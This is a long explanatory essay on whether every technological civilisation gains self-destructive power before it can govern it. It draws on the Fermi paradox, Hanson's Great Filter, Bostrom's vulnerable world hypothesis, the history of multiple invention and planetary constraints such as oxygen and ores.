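# Is the Dual-Use Threshold Universal? Whether Every Technological Civilisation Gains the Power to Destroy Itself Before It Can Govern That Power

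## What is the dual-use threshold, and who has said that every civilisation meets it?

A dual-use technology is one whose beneficial and harmful uses rest on the same knowledge or equipment. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a common fertiliser, but mixed with fuel oil it makes a cheap explosive used by both quarries and terrorists. Governments cannot ban the compound to prevent bombings without also depriving farmers of it, so they have to monitor who buys it and how much.

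The dual-use threshold is the point at which a society can destroy itself with its technology and cannot reliably prevent that. A fertiliser bomb that can bring down a building falls far short of it. Since the early 1960s, some astronomers and philosophers have suggested that other technological species (species that accumulate technical knowledge over generations) would reach this threshold too. If all of them would, the danger comes with technology itself; otherwise it comes from something about humans or Earth, and a differently built society might never face it.

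### Destructive power and governance

The threshold is a relation between two quantities, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let D be the greatest damage that a society could do to itself with the technology it has, after allowing for vaccines, shelters and other protection. Let G be the greatest destructive power that its governance can reliably hold in check, where governance means everything by which a society restrains dangerous uses of technology: norms, laws, treaties, policing, technical safeguards. Let X be the amount of damage that counts as destruction. A society has met the threshold when

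D ≥ X and D > G.

Nobody has a common unit for D and G, so comparing them helps organise the argument but doesn't measure anything. The comparison does show that inventing a terrible weapon is not enough to cross the threshold. A band of foragers with no police is safe from itself because nothing it owns could kill everyone, and a society with planet-wrecking machines under perfect control would be safe too. A society can also cross back by strengthening its governance, improving its protection, or settling several worlds so that the ruin of one would not destroy the whole society.

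Whether every civilisation meets the threshold depends largely on what counts as destruction. It can mean extinction, a collapse from which no technical society ever rises again, or billions of deaths followed by recovery after some centuries. More species will reach a lower bar, so the universal claim is easiest to defend for recoverable devastation. But recoverable devastation does little to explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) observes that collapses like those of Rome and the Maya set societies back a few hundred or a few thousand years, while some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A species on one of those planets could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

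The relevant outcome is what Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of a species' potential. One of his examples is a worldwide totalitarian regime that surveillance protects from revolution. In this example the catastrophe is itself a form of governance, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more governance always means more safety.

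### The convergence argument

The case for universality, which can go by the name of the convergence argument, has three premises:

- **Reach:** every lasting technological species arrives at technologies powerful enough to destroy it.
- **Asymmetry:** such technologies make destruction easier before they make protection adequate.
- **Lag:** governance improves more slowly than destructive power.

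Reach brings D up to X. Asymmetry rules out the possibility that a defence, such as a vaccine or a shield, arrives together with the weapon. Lag is meant to rule out the possibility that institutions are ready in time, but it is too weak as worded. If a species had very strong governance before it had any dangerous machines, G could still exceed D when D reached X, even though D was growing faster. So the argument requires that governance has fallen behind by then.

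For every technological species to meet the threshold, all three premises must hold for each one. Someone who thinks that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of holding for a given species, independently of the others, should expect only about half of technological species to meet the threshold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Lethality is the separate claim that most civilisations that reach the threshold do not survive it. Writers often conflate this with the convergence argument that every civilisation reaches the threshold, but either can be true without the other. If a thousand civilisations all reached the threshold and nine hundred survived, the convergence argument would be correct and lethality would be false. The reverse would be true if only ten of the thousand reached it and all ten died.

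### Why astronomers took it up

Much of the early discussion came from people listening for radio signals. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where the aliens were, after they had been talking about a run of flying-saucer reports. NASA's *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self-Destruct?* (2017) retells the story and lists self-destruction among the more unsettling answers.

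The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is forceful because other civilisations would have had plenty of time to get here. The astronomer Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that colonising the Galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is roughly 1.9 billion years older.

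The Drake equation, which dates from 1961 and bears the name of the radio astronomer Frank Drake, turns the question into a product. In compressed form it reads

N = R × L,

where N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy now, R is the number that arise per year, and L is the average number of years for which one remains detectable. R is itself a chain of factors, running from the birth rate of stars to the fraction of inhabited planets on which somebody builds a transmitter. An early rough guess put R at about one per year, in which case N simply equals L, and the number of voices in the Galaxy comes down to how long each one lasts.

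L can differ greatly from the time a typical civilisation takes to destroy itself. It is a mean, so a few long-lived civilisations can make it large even if most die early. If ninety-nine civilisations in a hundred die a century after they become detectable, and the hundredth lasts ten million years, L is about 100,000 years. A civilisation can also fall silent without dying. The astronomer von Hoerner thought that other interests, which we cannot now predict, would probably replace the present dominance of science and technology. And as the economist Hanson (1998) points out in *The Great Filter*, the usual form of the equation assumes that a civilisation, once gone, never returns.

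Hanson divides the path from dead matter to a visible civilisation into nine steps. The first seven are the right star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life and big-brained tool users. The eighth is where humans are now, and the ninth is an explosion of colonisation across space. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in view seems to have taken the ninth step, so at least one of the steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls whatever makes the path so improbable the Great Filter. It may lie behind humanity, for instance in the origin of life, or ahead of it, where self-destruction is a candidate.

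### From von Hoerner to Bostrom

Von Hoerner was among the first to consider self-destruction as a factor in the search for signals from other civilisations, in a 1961 paper in *Science*. According to Time's *Advice from Space*, he argued that planets suitable for life may be fairly common and that some may have creatures able to send radio messages between the stars. He weighed this abundance against the limited lifetime of a technical civilisation.

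Von Hoerner explained his grounds years later in an interview with Mirjana Gearhart for the magazine *Cosmic Search* (Gearhart, in *von Hoerner on SETI*). Humans know of only one civilisation. From a sample of one, he said, a statistician can estimate the average but not the error. The assumption that humanity is typical is therefore the best available guess, but nobody knows how wrong it is. Every later version of the argument that generalises from human history depends on this very weak assumption.

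Von Hoerner also thought a civilisation could fail in two ways. It may blow itself up, or it may protect itself with so many rules that it suppresses curiosity along with danger and stagnates. He suspected that there might be little middle ground, but he did not believe that this fate could be universal. He assumed that the Galaxy had about a billion habitable planets, and saw no reason to rule out "an exception or two in a billion of cases."

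The Soviet astronomer I. S. Shklovskii and the American Carl Sagan were more hopeful. In a passage from *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), reproduced on the quotation site Babelio, they guess that between 50,000 and a million civilisations substantially more advanced than humanity exist in the Galaxy today. If one new civilisation arises each year, such numbers require a mean lifetime of 50,000 to a million years, and a slower birth rate requires a longer one. If these figures are right, at least some civilisations must outlive their first dangerous technologies by a very wide margin. As the arithmetic of L shows, that is still compatible with a high death rate among the rest.

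Listening for signals appealed to people in this circle partly because a signal would be evidence that a civilisation had survived. According to an article from the radio-astronomy organisation NAAPO, a single message from space would prove that a society can live through "technological adolescence". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used the same image in a 2026 essay. One message would refute the claim that no civilisation survives, but it would not refute the convergence argument, because the senders might have met the threshold and got past it.

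The best-known statement of the idea is in Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagines a sequence that "might be" familiar on many worlds: life evolves, intelligence emerges, and intelligent beings discover laws of nature that let them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and pass safely through what he calls the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan presents the threshold as common but does not estimate what share of civilisations perish.

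Sagan's evidence from Earth is largely a list of dates. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s. Scientists didn't discover that CFCs attack the ozone layer until 1974, and a worldwide ban on producing them was taking effect about fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but in Sagan's account nobody understood the global consequences of using them in large numbers until 1983. These dates are decent evidence for one kind of lag, in which people learn how dangerous something is decades after they start making it. The response to CFCs was also a success, and fairly quick once scientists had discovered the danger.

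Sagan also argued that every civilisation meets the threshold for a reason that doesn't depend on human nature. Asteroids and comets endanger every planetary society in the long run, so any civilisation that survives must learn to travel in space and move them. It could presumably use the same ability to send an asteroid towards a planet, and Sagan listed asteroid deflection among self-made dangers. The argument is weakest on timescale. The impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs came 65 million years ago, so a species could keep to less dangerous technologies for a very long time before an impact threatened it.

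His account does not, however, support the convergence argument on asymmetry. He describes the technologies that threaten humanity and the means of averting those threats as products of the same science, "racing neck and neck," which gives no general reason to expect destruction to arrive first.

Sagan and the astronomer William Newman proposed that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose so much of their aggression that they never spread aggressively through the Galaxy. Hanson objects that this would have to happen almost without fail to explain the empty sky, and that they give no reason to expect such regularity. He finds it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at the human stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin. Even that would leave most of the filter unexplained. His illustrative model has eleven hard steps, each passed by about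 one candidate in a hundred, so about one in 10²² passes them all. If self-destruction accounts for a factor of a million, biology and astronomy must account for the remaining factor of 10¹⁶.

Hanson therefore puts most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence, the part he thinks scientists understand least. But in the same model, humanity has about a one per cent chance of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonisation.

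Bostrom's 2008 essay gives the most exact statement of what a technological filter would require. There would have to be some possible technology that (a) virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations discover and (b) leads almost universally to existential disaster. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes don't qualify, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. Condition (a) is reach, while (b) combines asymmetry, lag and lethality. The claim that every civilisation reaches the threshold is most easily confused here with the claim that almost all are destroyed, but a technology could satisfy (a) and still fail (b) because most civilisations cope with it. Bostrom says only that it is "not farfetched" to suppose such a technology exists, and he names none that meets both conditions. He later gave the idea more structure in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some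 level of technology devastates civilisation by default unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

### The rival view

The rival view is that the threshold results from human politics, human psychology and Earth's resources. People who hold this view can agree that humanity is in serious danger, but they deny that we can infer much about other species from that danger.

Sagan's explanations give this view a good deal of support. He says humanity might fail to protect itself because of corruption, short-sighted leaders, and too many quarrelling ethnic groups and nation-states. He also says people could not simply retreat to a safe agrarian technology, because envy, competition and the wish for self-betterment would soon undo the retreat. These reasons are drawn from human behaviour, and might not apply to a species that had lived under one government since its stone age or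 had little appetite for rivalry. Material conditions matter too. Whatever its temperament, a technological species on a planet with little accessible uranium would have a different history from that of our twentieth century.

Ćirković also objects on methodological grounds to lethality, the claim that all civilisations destroy themselves soon after they develop nuclear weapons. It assumes that many separate local histories, with no contact between them, all happen to end in the same way. He prefers explanations that rely on few independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst that sterilises a large part of the Galaxy at once. This is a good objection to any explanation that needs human-style politics to recur a billion times. It is weaker against an explanation based on physics, because the laws of nature are a shared cause. If they make a weapon easy to build and a defence against it hard,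 they do so on every planet.

Hanson gives the best reply on the psychological side, though he wasn't arguing for the threshold. He traces competition to selection rather than to anything peculiarly human. In any population that varies and reproduces, the creatures whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future. To escape this, a society would need global control over reproduction, and probably over local economic growth and the spread of ideas too. If he is right, rivalry and technical expansion should be common among technological species. But he also says that social scientists have good reasons to expect competitive populations to tend to avoid wars with severe consequences, so the same process that would drive other species towards dangerous technology might also make them careful with it.

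The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, whose book prompted the NASA article, partly supports the rival view. He thinks humans are more likely than not to find ways to work together against global threats. That is a reason to doubt that the threshold is lethal for humans, the only case anyone can study, but it leaves open whether other species would ever need to cooperate in this way.

To defend universality, one must show that reach, asymmetry and lag each follow from something all technological species share, such as physics, natural selection or the logic of accumulating knowledge. A critic can undermine the argument by showing that any one of the three depends on a chance feature of Earth. Reach is the obvious one to examine first, because it depends on particular ores, fuels and lines of research.

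## Would another technological species arrive at the same dangerous technologies?

The first premise, reach, can hold even if technological species arrive at different dangerous technologies. If one species builds hydrogen bombs and another breeds a plague it cannot stop, both satisfy the premise. This makes reach easier to defend than Bostrom's technological filter, which requires virtually every advanced civilisation to discover one particular technology.

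Suppose that five possible technologies could each destroy a species, and that a given species has a 40 per cent chance of finding each one. If the five chances are independent, the species has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). They probably aren't independent, though, because a species that never learned to smelt metal would be likely to miss several of the five. Whether a species finds any of them therefore depends much more on conditions that close off whole families of technology at once than on the odds against any single invention.

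### Intelligence without technology

Intelligence doesn't guarantee technology, because a species also has to keep what earlier generations worked out and add to it. Octopuses solve puzzles and open jars, but many live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young learn nothing from her. Some bottlenose dolphins in Western Australia learn from their mothers to wear a sponge on the snout while searching the sea floor for fish, but as far as biologists know, no dolphin has developed the sponge into a better tool.

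Language may be the hardest part of that. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the genetic code and symbolic language are the two great obstacles between lifeless matter and a technological society. Most animal signals concern the signaller and its immediate situation, whereas a sentence can refer to things that are absent or imaginary. They argue that such codes are hard to evolve because a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two have to develop together. They also point out that Hanson's nine steps leave language out. Other researchers doubt that such improbable steps exist. Mills and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, explain the timing of human origins by a series of environmental changes that made Earth habitable for more complex life.

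A counterexample to the premise that technological species reach the power to destroy themselves would be a species that has language and traditions, improves its techniques for a million years, and never comes near anything that could destroy it. A planet of octopuses would not qualify, because octopuses do not accumulate technical knowledge and the premise covers only species that do. Such planets would mean only that fewer species are ever at risk.

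### Shared physics and repeated inventions

The best reason to expect convergence is that all species live under the same physical laws. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, bases this on well-established symmetries in physics, including the principle that an experiment's result does not depend on where or when it is done. Chemistry is universal for the same reason, so an explosive that works on Earth works anywhere. Bertolami does not extend the claim to biology, geology or history, which he thinks depend more on how each world happened to develop. Physical law also determines only which weapons are possible, not whether anyone will look for them.

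The usual evidence about what inventors find comes from cases in which several of them found the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), the telephone (Bell and Gray) and the steamboat (five claimants). Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

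In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton suggested that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Another species might well have the knowledge and tools but too few investigators working on the problem, since what investigators attend to depends partly on what their society needs.

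A list of coincidences doesn't show how often they happen. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, one study found that more than one team had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that about 2.5 per cent of projects were beaten to publication. For American patents, the number of formal disputes over who invented something first suggests a rate of only about 0.02 per cent.

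The figures for famous inventions are far higher. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the technology writer Brian Potter examined some 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them, including 72 that more than one inventor completed or nearly completed. The larger count is generous because it includes workable descriptions that nobody built, such as a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, but even the smaller one is 38 per cent of the sample. Potter suspects that his figures are higher than Clancy's because important problems attract more people. Weapons capable of destroying a civilisation would presumably be important to anyone with rivals, so Potter's sample is probably the better guide to them.

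Clancy also asks how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. He worries that this makes progress fragile, which is reasonable over twenty years. But at 2 per cent a year, the chance that the idea stays undiscovered for three hundred years is only about 0.2 per cent (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). A species that lasts a million years is almost as likely to find the idea eventually at a slow rate of rediscovery as at a fast one, provided that somebody keeps asking the relevant questions.

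That proviso limits what this kind of evidence can show. Edison and his English rival Joseph Swan both worked on the light bulb, but they had inherited the same physics and wanted to light the same sort of rooms. When human researchers lose contact with each other, their interests diverge quite quickly. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides' research topics diverged more each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who might have known, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

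### Would alien minds find the same ideas?

Two essays in a 1985 book on alien intelligence, edited by Edward Regis, give opposite answers to this question. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argues that aliens would think much as we do. He starts from the limits on space, time and materials that every problem-solver faces. To manage scarce resources, he argues, any intelligence needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also argues that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical, which he calls the sparseness principle.

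The principle came partly from an experiment in which Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list every possible Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to a finite set of rules. They began with the smallest sets of rules and got through the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A machine that counted in a truly different way would have to be much more complicated, so a mind searching through simple processes would come across ordinary counting many times before it found the alternative.

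Arithmetic is rigid in the same way. If we removed 4 from the number system and made 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5, 7 and 9 would have to be even. Making the rest of arithmetic consistent with this would only give the old numbers new names.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says that they may cover only fairly early stages of mental evolution, when a species still cares about survival and controlling the physical world. That limit matters less here than it seems to, because a species at that stage is the kind that would build powerful weapons. Complexity is the bigger problem. Sparseness holds where there are few simple alternatives, and by Minsky's own reasoning the constraint loosens as structures grow. It gives good grounds to expect arithmetic on other planets, and perhaps some basic mechanics, but much weaker grounds to expect anything as complex as a gene synthesiser.

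The philosopher Nicholas Rescher takes the other side, arguing in *Extraterrestrial Science* that natural science is not inevitable for thinking beings and that "substantial obstacles" lie on the path from intelligence to science. What a species investigates depends on its body, senses and culture. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he adds that an alien science would deal with the same world as ours but would probably differ in its subject matter, its concepts and how it formulates results.

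In *Science is indeed special*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Keaton (2017) playfully imagines microscopic creatures whose eyes register single photons and whose hands can feel single atoms. They experience a world of sudden jumps, and smooth, continuous time is foreign to them. Humans spent more than two centuries on Newton's mechanics before they noticed quantum effects. Keaton's creatures would presumably start with those effects and find Newton's falling apples strange.

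Rescher's case is strong on what a species studies and when, but weaker on whether it ends up with dangerous machines, because people with different theories can build the same device, and people with no theory sometimes can too. In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) considers the possibility that alien technology might arise independently of theoretical understanding. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* makes the same point about alien visitors who cannot explain how their blasters work and may not care. Humans used steam engines to pump out mines long before physicists understood heat, and doctors inoculated people against smallpox without knowing what a virus was.

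How strongly Rescher's argument counts against another species developing the same weapon therefore depends on the weapon. A species could breed more harmful microbes by trial and error. It is much harder to see how it could arrive at a nuclear bomb that way, because the bomb requires a large industrial effort that nobody would begin without a theory predicting that it would work.

### The Old World and the Americas

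Kelly concedes in an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result each time. The nearest thing to a second run is the history of the Americas. People arrived there from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge roughly 11,000 years ago. Apart from some contact across the Bering Strait and a short-lived Norse settlement, the two populations then developed almost entirely separately until 1492.

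Many developments occurred independently in the Old World and the Americas. Farmers in Mexico domesticated squash and maize within a few thousand years of the first wheat fields in the Middle East. States arose in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, and in Mexico and Peru some three thousand years later. Mesoamerican scribes developed writing independently of Sumer and China, and Andean smiths made bronze. The Maya and the Babylonians each devised a sign for zero.

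Other inventions happened only once. No indigenous American society smelted iron or made gunpowder. Mexican craftsmen put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody in the Americas built carts, probably in part because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. Conversely, Mesoamericans were processing rubber more than three thousand years before Charles Goodyear vulcanised it, and the Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people using knotted cords for records and no writing in the usual sense.

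The comparison supports convergence on food production and large-scale organisation, but gives much weaker support for convergence on weapons. Gunpowder seems to have been invented only once, in China around the ninth century, and to have spread from there. Nobody knows whether people in the Americas would eventually have invented it, because contact with the Old World ended their independent development. A delay of three thousand years would be trivial on the timescale relevant to whether a species ever develops a technology, but we cannot distinguish a delay from a permanent absence until the technology appears.

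The two runs also weren't fully independent. *Homo sapiens* went without farming for most of its roughly 300,000 years, then took it up on both sides of the Pacific soon after the last ice age, which suggests that a change in the climate prompted both starts. More importantly, both populations had the same hands and brains, lived on the same planet, and had language, fire and stone tools before they separated. The comparison holds constant nearly everything that could differ in another species. It offers some evidence about how human societies develop, but it can't settle what a species with other senses or another social life would do.

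### Oxygen, land and ores

A lack of oxygen is the best-studied condition that might rule out many technologies at once on a planet. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that advanced technology needs open fire and that open fire needs more oxygen than animals do. Their main evidence comes from experiments with burning paper. In an atmosphere like Earth's, paper will not burn below about 16 per cent oxygen. Ignition is very unlikely below 18.5 per cent and certain only above 20 per cent. They set the practical threshold at 18 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in Earth's air today.

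Animals can live on less oxygen than an open fire needs. According to the estimates that Balbi and Frank cite, a creature about a millimetre long, the minimum size for a basic circulatory system, needs around 2 per cent, and one the size of the smallest living mammals needs about 12 per cent. A planet with 12 to 18 per cent oxygen might therefore support fairly large animals, possibly intelligent ones, that could never light a fire in the open. Earth may have been in this range between about 200 and 180 million years ago.

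Fire is linked to technology through metalworking. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and human smiths reached such temperatures by burning wood and charcoal. Balbi and Frank consider other sources of heat, such as focused starlight, geothermal energy and natural nuclear reactors, but none is as portable or as widely available as plant fuel. Other chemicals are also poor substitutes for oxygen. Fluorine and chlorine can sustain combustion, but they are too reactive to build up in an atmosphere.

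This bottleneck is plausible, though the evidence for it comes from the history of a single planet. Balbi and Frank use the radio telescope as their standard of advanced technology because they want to know which civilisations astronomers could detect. A species doesn't need a radio telescope to destroy itself. Even if it never melted copper, it might still spend a hundred thousand years breeding crops, animals and microbes.

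Dry land matters too, because an intelligent species in an ocean can't light a fire however much oxygen is in the air above it. Bertolami mentions recent work on how strongly complex life depends on continents, oceans and plate tectonics. If complex life does depend on these, most planets that have it also have some land, but their most intelligent inhabitants may not live there. An ocean species couldn't reach the threshold by any route that depends on furnaces. Biological routes would stay open in principle, although human biologists relied on glass lenses and steel instruments, which also came out of furnaces. An underwater civilisation might therefore never reach the threshold, or its first great danger might be an engineered disease, where for humans it was the bomb.

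An atmosphere that allows fire may also expose a civilisation to the danger of changing its own climate. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021) considers whether a civilisation-building species may need air that is rich in oxygen and poor in carbon dioxide. On Earth, animals can tolerate at most about 50,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the lethal level for humans may be ten times lower. If the same holds elsewhere, the paper infers that civilisations that change their own climate should be common.

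A simple formula helps to explain why. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, estimate warming in degrees as

ΔT ≈ 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

where C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide and C the new one. On a planet that starts at 280 parts per million, as Earth did before industry, adding another 280 gives about 3.7 degrees. On a planet that starts at 2,800, the same addition gives about half a degree. So species that evolved in air like ours are especially able to disrupt their climate by burning things. The authors of the 2021 paper leave open how much energy anyone could get from combustion on a world with a great deal of carbon dioxide. And climate change only counts towards reach if it can destroy a society, which is a much stronger claim than that it can do serious harm.

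Ores and fuels vary too. Much of Earth's coal comes from plants that died around 300 million years ago, and a species on a world without such deposits would have to industrialise on charcoal, wind and falling water. It would probably do so slowly, if at all. If its rocks held little fissile uranium, it might avoid the nuclear danger. A slower start wouldn't stop a species from eventually reaching the threshold, but it could give its institutions thousands of extra years to develop. The same applies to a society rebuilding after a collapse, which could salvage its ancestors' steel but would lack the coal they had burned.

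### The order of discovery

Some technologies have to come before others because the later ones depend on them. On any planet, a species must learn to work metal before it can build a jet engine. But many technologies don't depend on each other and can arrive in either order. Clancy's figures suggest that individual ideas can easily be delayed by decades, so the order in which a species finds two unrelated technologies is much less certain than whether it eventually finds both.

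Humans tested a nuclear weapon in 1945 and launched the first satellite in 1957. With only twelve years between them, the order could easily have been reversed. But nearly seventy years after that satellite, nobody has built a self-sufficient settlement in space. To settle space before it had nuclear weapons, a species would have to develop the weapons much later than humans did or have a much easier route off its planet.

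Gravity could provide the easier route. The standard rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's mass at launch to its mass when the fuel has run out as

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ),

where Δv is the change in speed that the journey requires and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit from Earth takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, and a good hydrogen-oxygen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the ratio is about 8.5. From a planet like Mars the journey takes about 4 kilometres per second, and the ratio falls to about 2.5. Small planets tend to lose their air, however, as Mars has lost most of its own, so the worlds that are easiest to leave may also be among the least likely to produce anyone who wants to.

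A species that had settled several worlds before it developed such weapons would face a different threshold from ours. The damage X that counts as destruction would be much larger, because a war or plague would have to reach every settlement. But early spaceflight would also increase D, because engines that can move large masses between planets can also drop them on cities. Sagan saw the same problem in asteroid deflection.

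Early political unity would change G instead. Suppose a species formed a single stable government while its worst weapon was still the crossbow. When it later discovered nuclear fission, it would have no rival states to race against and might never build a large arsenal. It could still be vulnerable to a civil war, an accident or a small group with a laboratory, and whether it crossed the threshold would depend on how well its government could deal with those dangers. Some species might never cross it, even though reach was true of them.

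Even civilisations that start with the same technology may develop differently. Haqq-Misra and colleagues draw on ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, all of which begin with today's technology and assume that humans survive. In one group, industry pollutes the air far more than it does now. In three of the ten, the atmosphere is the same as it was before farming began. The scenarios are imagined and have no probabilities attached, but they give some reason to doubt that human technological history so far is the start of a standard sequence.

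The order in which defences and weapons appear within a single field also matters. Smallpox vaccines came long before anyone could engineer a virus, whereas nuclear weapons arrived with no defence that could stop a large attack. A species that usually developed the defence first could acquire many dangerous technologies and still be safe.

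## Does growing technical power always favour destruction over protection?

The second premise, asymmetry, is that dangerous technologies make destruction easier before they make protection adequate. Nuclear weapons support this premise but smallpox vaccines count against it, so it needs a general reason why destruction should tend to come first.

The strongest version of the view that technical power favours destruction is that attack always stays ahead of defence. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), says that attack technologies develop faster than defensive ones throughout society, and that a small group will eventually be able to destroy humanity. He suggests that this might explain the Fermi paradox. His general reason is that complexity makes attack easier and defence harder, but he offers no measurements, so his claim needs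 evidence from other sources.

### Why breaking things might be easier

Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, and only one is alphabetical. Anyone can ruin that order by shuffling the books, but to restore it you have to know where each book goes. In bodies, power grids and cities too, far more arrangements of the parts fail than work. This is a matter of counting, so it should be as true for another species as for us.

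Like the things it destroys, a weapon works only if its parts are arranged in one of a few ways. If the explosives around the core of a nuclear bomb go off slightly out of step, the bomb fizzles. Random damage is easy to cause but usually small, and anything that could destroy a whole society has to be a well-ordered machine or organism. Duplication also protects societies. If a species lived in ten settlements, and a disaster had an independent, even chance of ruining each one, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Having many settlements helps much less against a single cause that can reach them all, such as a disease that travels with trade.

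Energy is a better argument for asymmetry. A ship of a thousand tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries ½mv² ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or about 100,000 megatons of TNT, which is about 7,000 times the yield of the largest bomb the United States ever tested. Any species that can send such a ship to another star can also aim it at a planet, whatever its temperament or politics. Some sources of energy are much safer, though. Solar panels across a desert might power a continent, but nobody can make them deliver a year's output in a second, so a species that ran on sunlight could have plenty of energy and little explosive power.

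A small act can have very large effects if it releases something that copies itself. If one infected person infects two others, and each of those infects two more, the 33rd round of infection alone would include more people than live on Earth (2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion). Real epidemics slow down long before that because fewer people are left who can catch the disease. Protection can also copy itself. A vaccinated body makes its own antibodies, and the recipe for a treatment can be shared almost for free. Replication therefore magnifies the efforts of both sides, and the attacker's advantage is mostly that they act first.

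Finally, knowledge becomes easier to acquire and use. A calculation that occupied the best physicists of one generation becomes an exercise for students in the next, and equipment that once filled a laboratory comes to fit on a bench. The number of people needed to cause a given harm therefore tends to fall until something other than knowledge becomes the obstacle. The principle of the atomic bomb is now in textbooks, but making one still takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than seventy years after the first were built.

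When knowledge becomes easier to get, protectors gain it too, and they presumably outnumber the people who want to kill everyone. But their numbers help less when a single successful attack is enough to do it.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. Humans have drawn many balls so far, none of them black. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he doesn't think our technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

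Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, Szilard also realised that anyone could set one off by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, people would wonder why, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would find the method anyway.

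In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities might respond to the destruction of a few cities by trying to confiscate all the glass and batteries, using informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. Even then, the survivors would remember or rediscover the method, and the danger would return as soon as they could make glass and electricity again.

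If nuclear physics had worked like this, every species with glass, metal and batteries would have faced the same danger. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, he proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and diverse motives.

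Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu, but far short of the permanent ruin that a technological Great Filter would require. Bostrom regards the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

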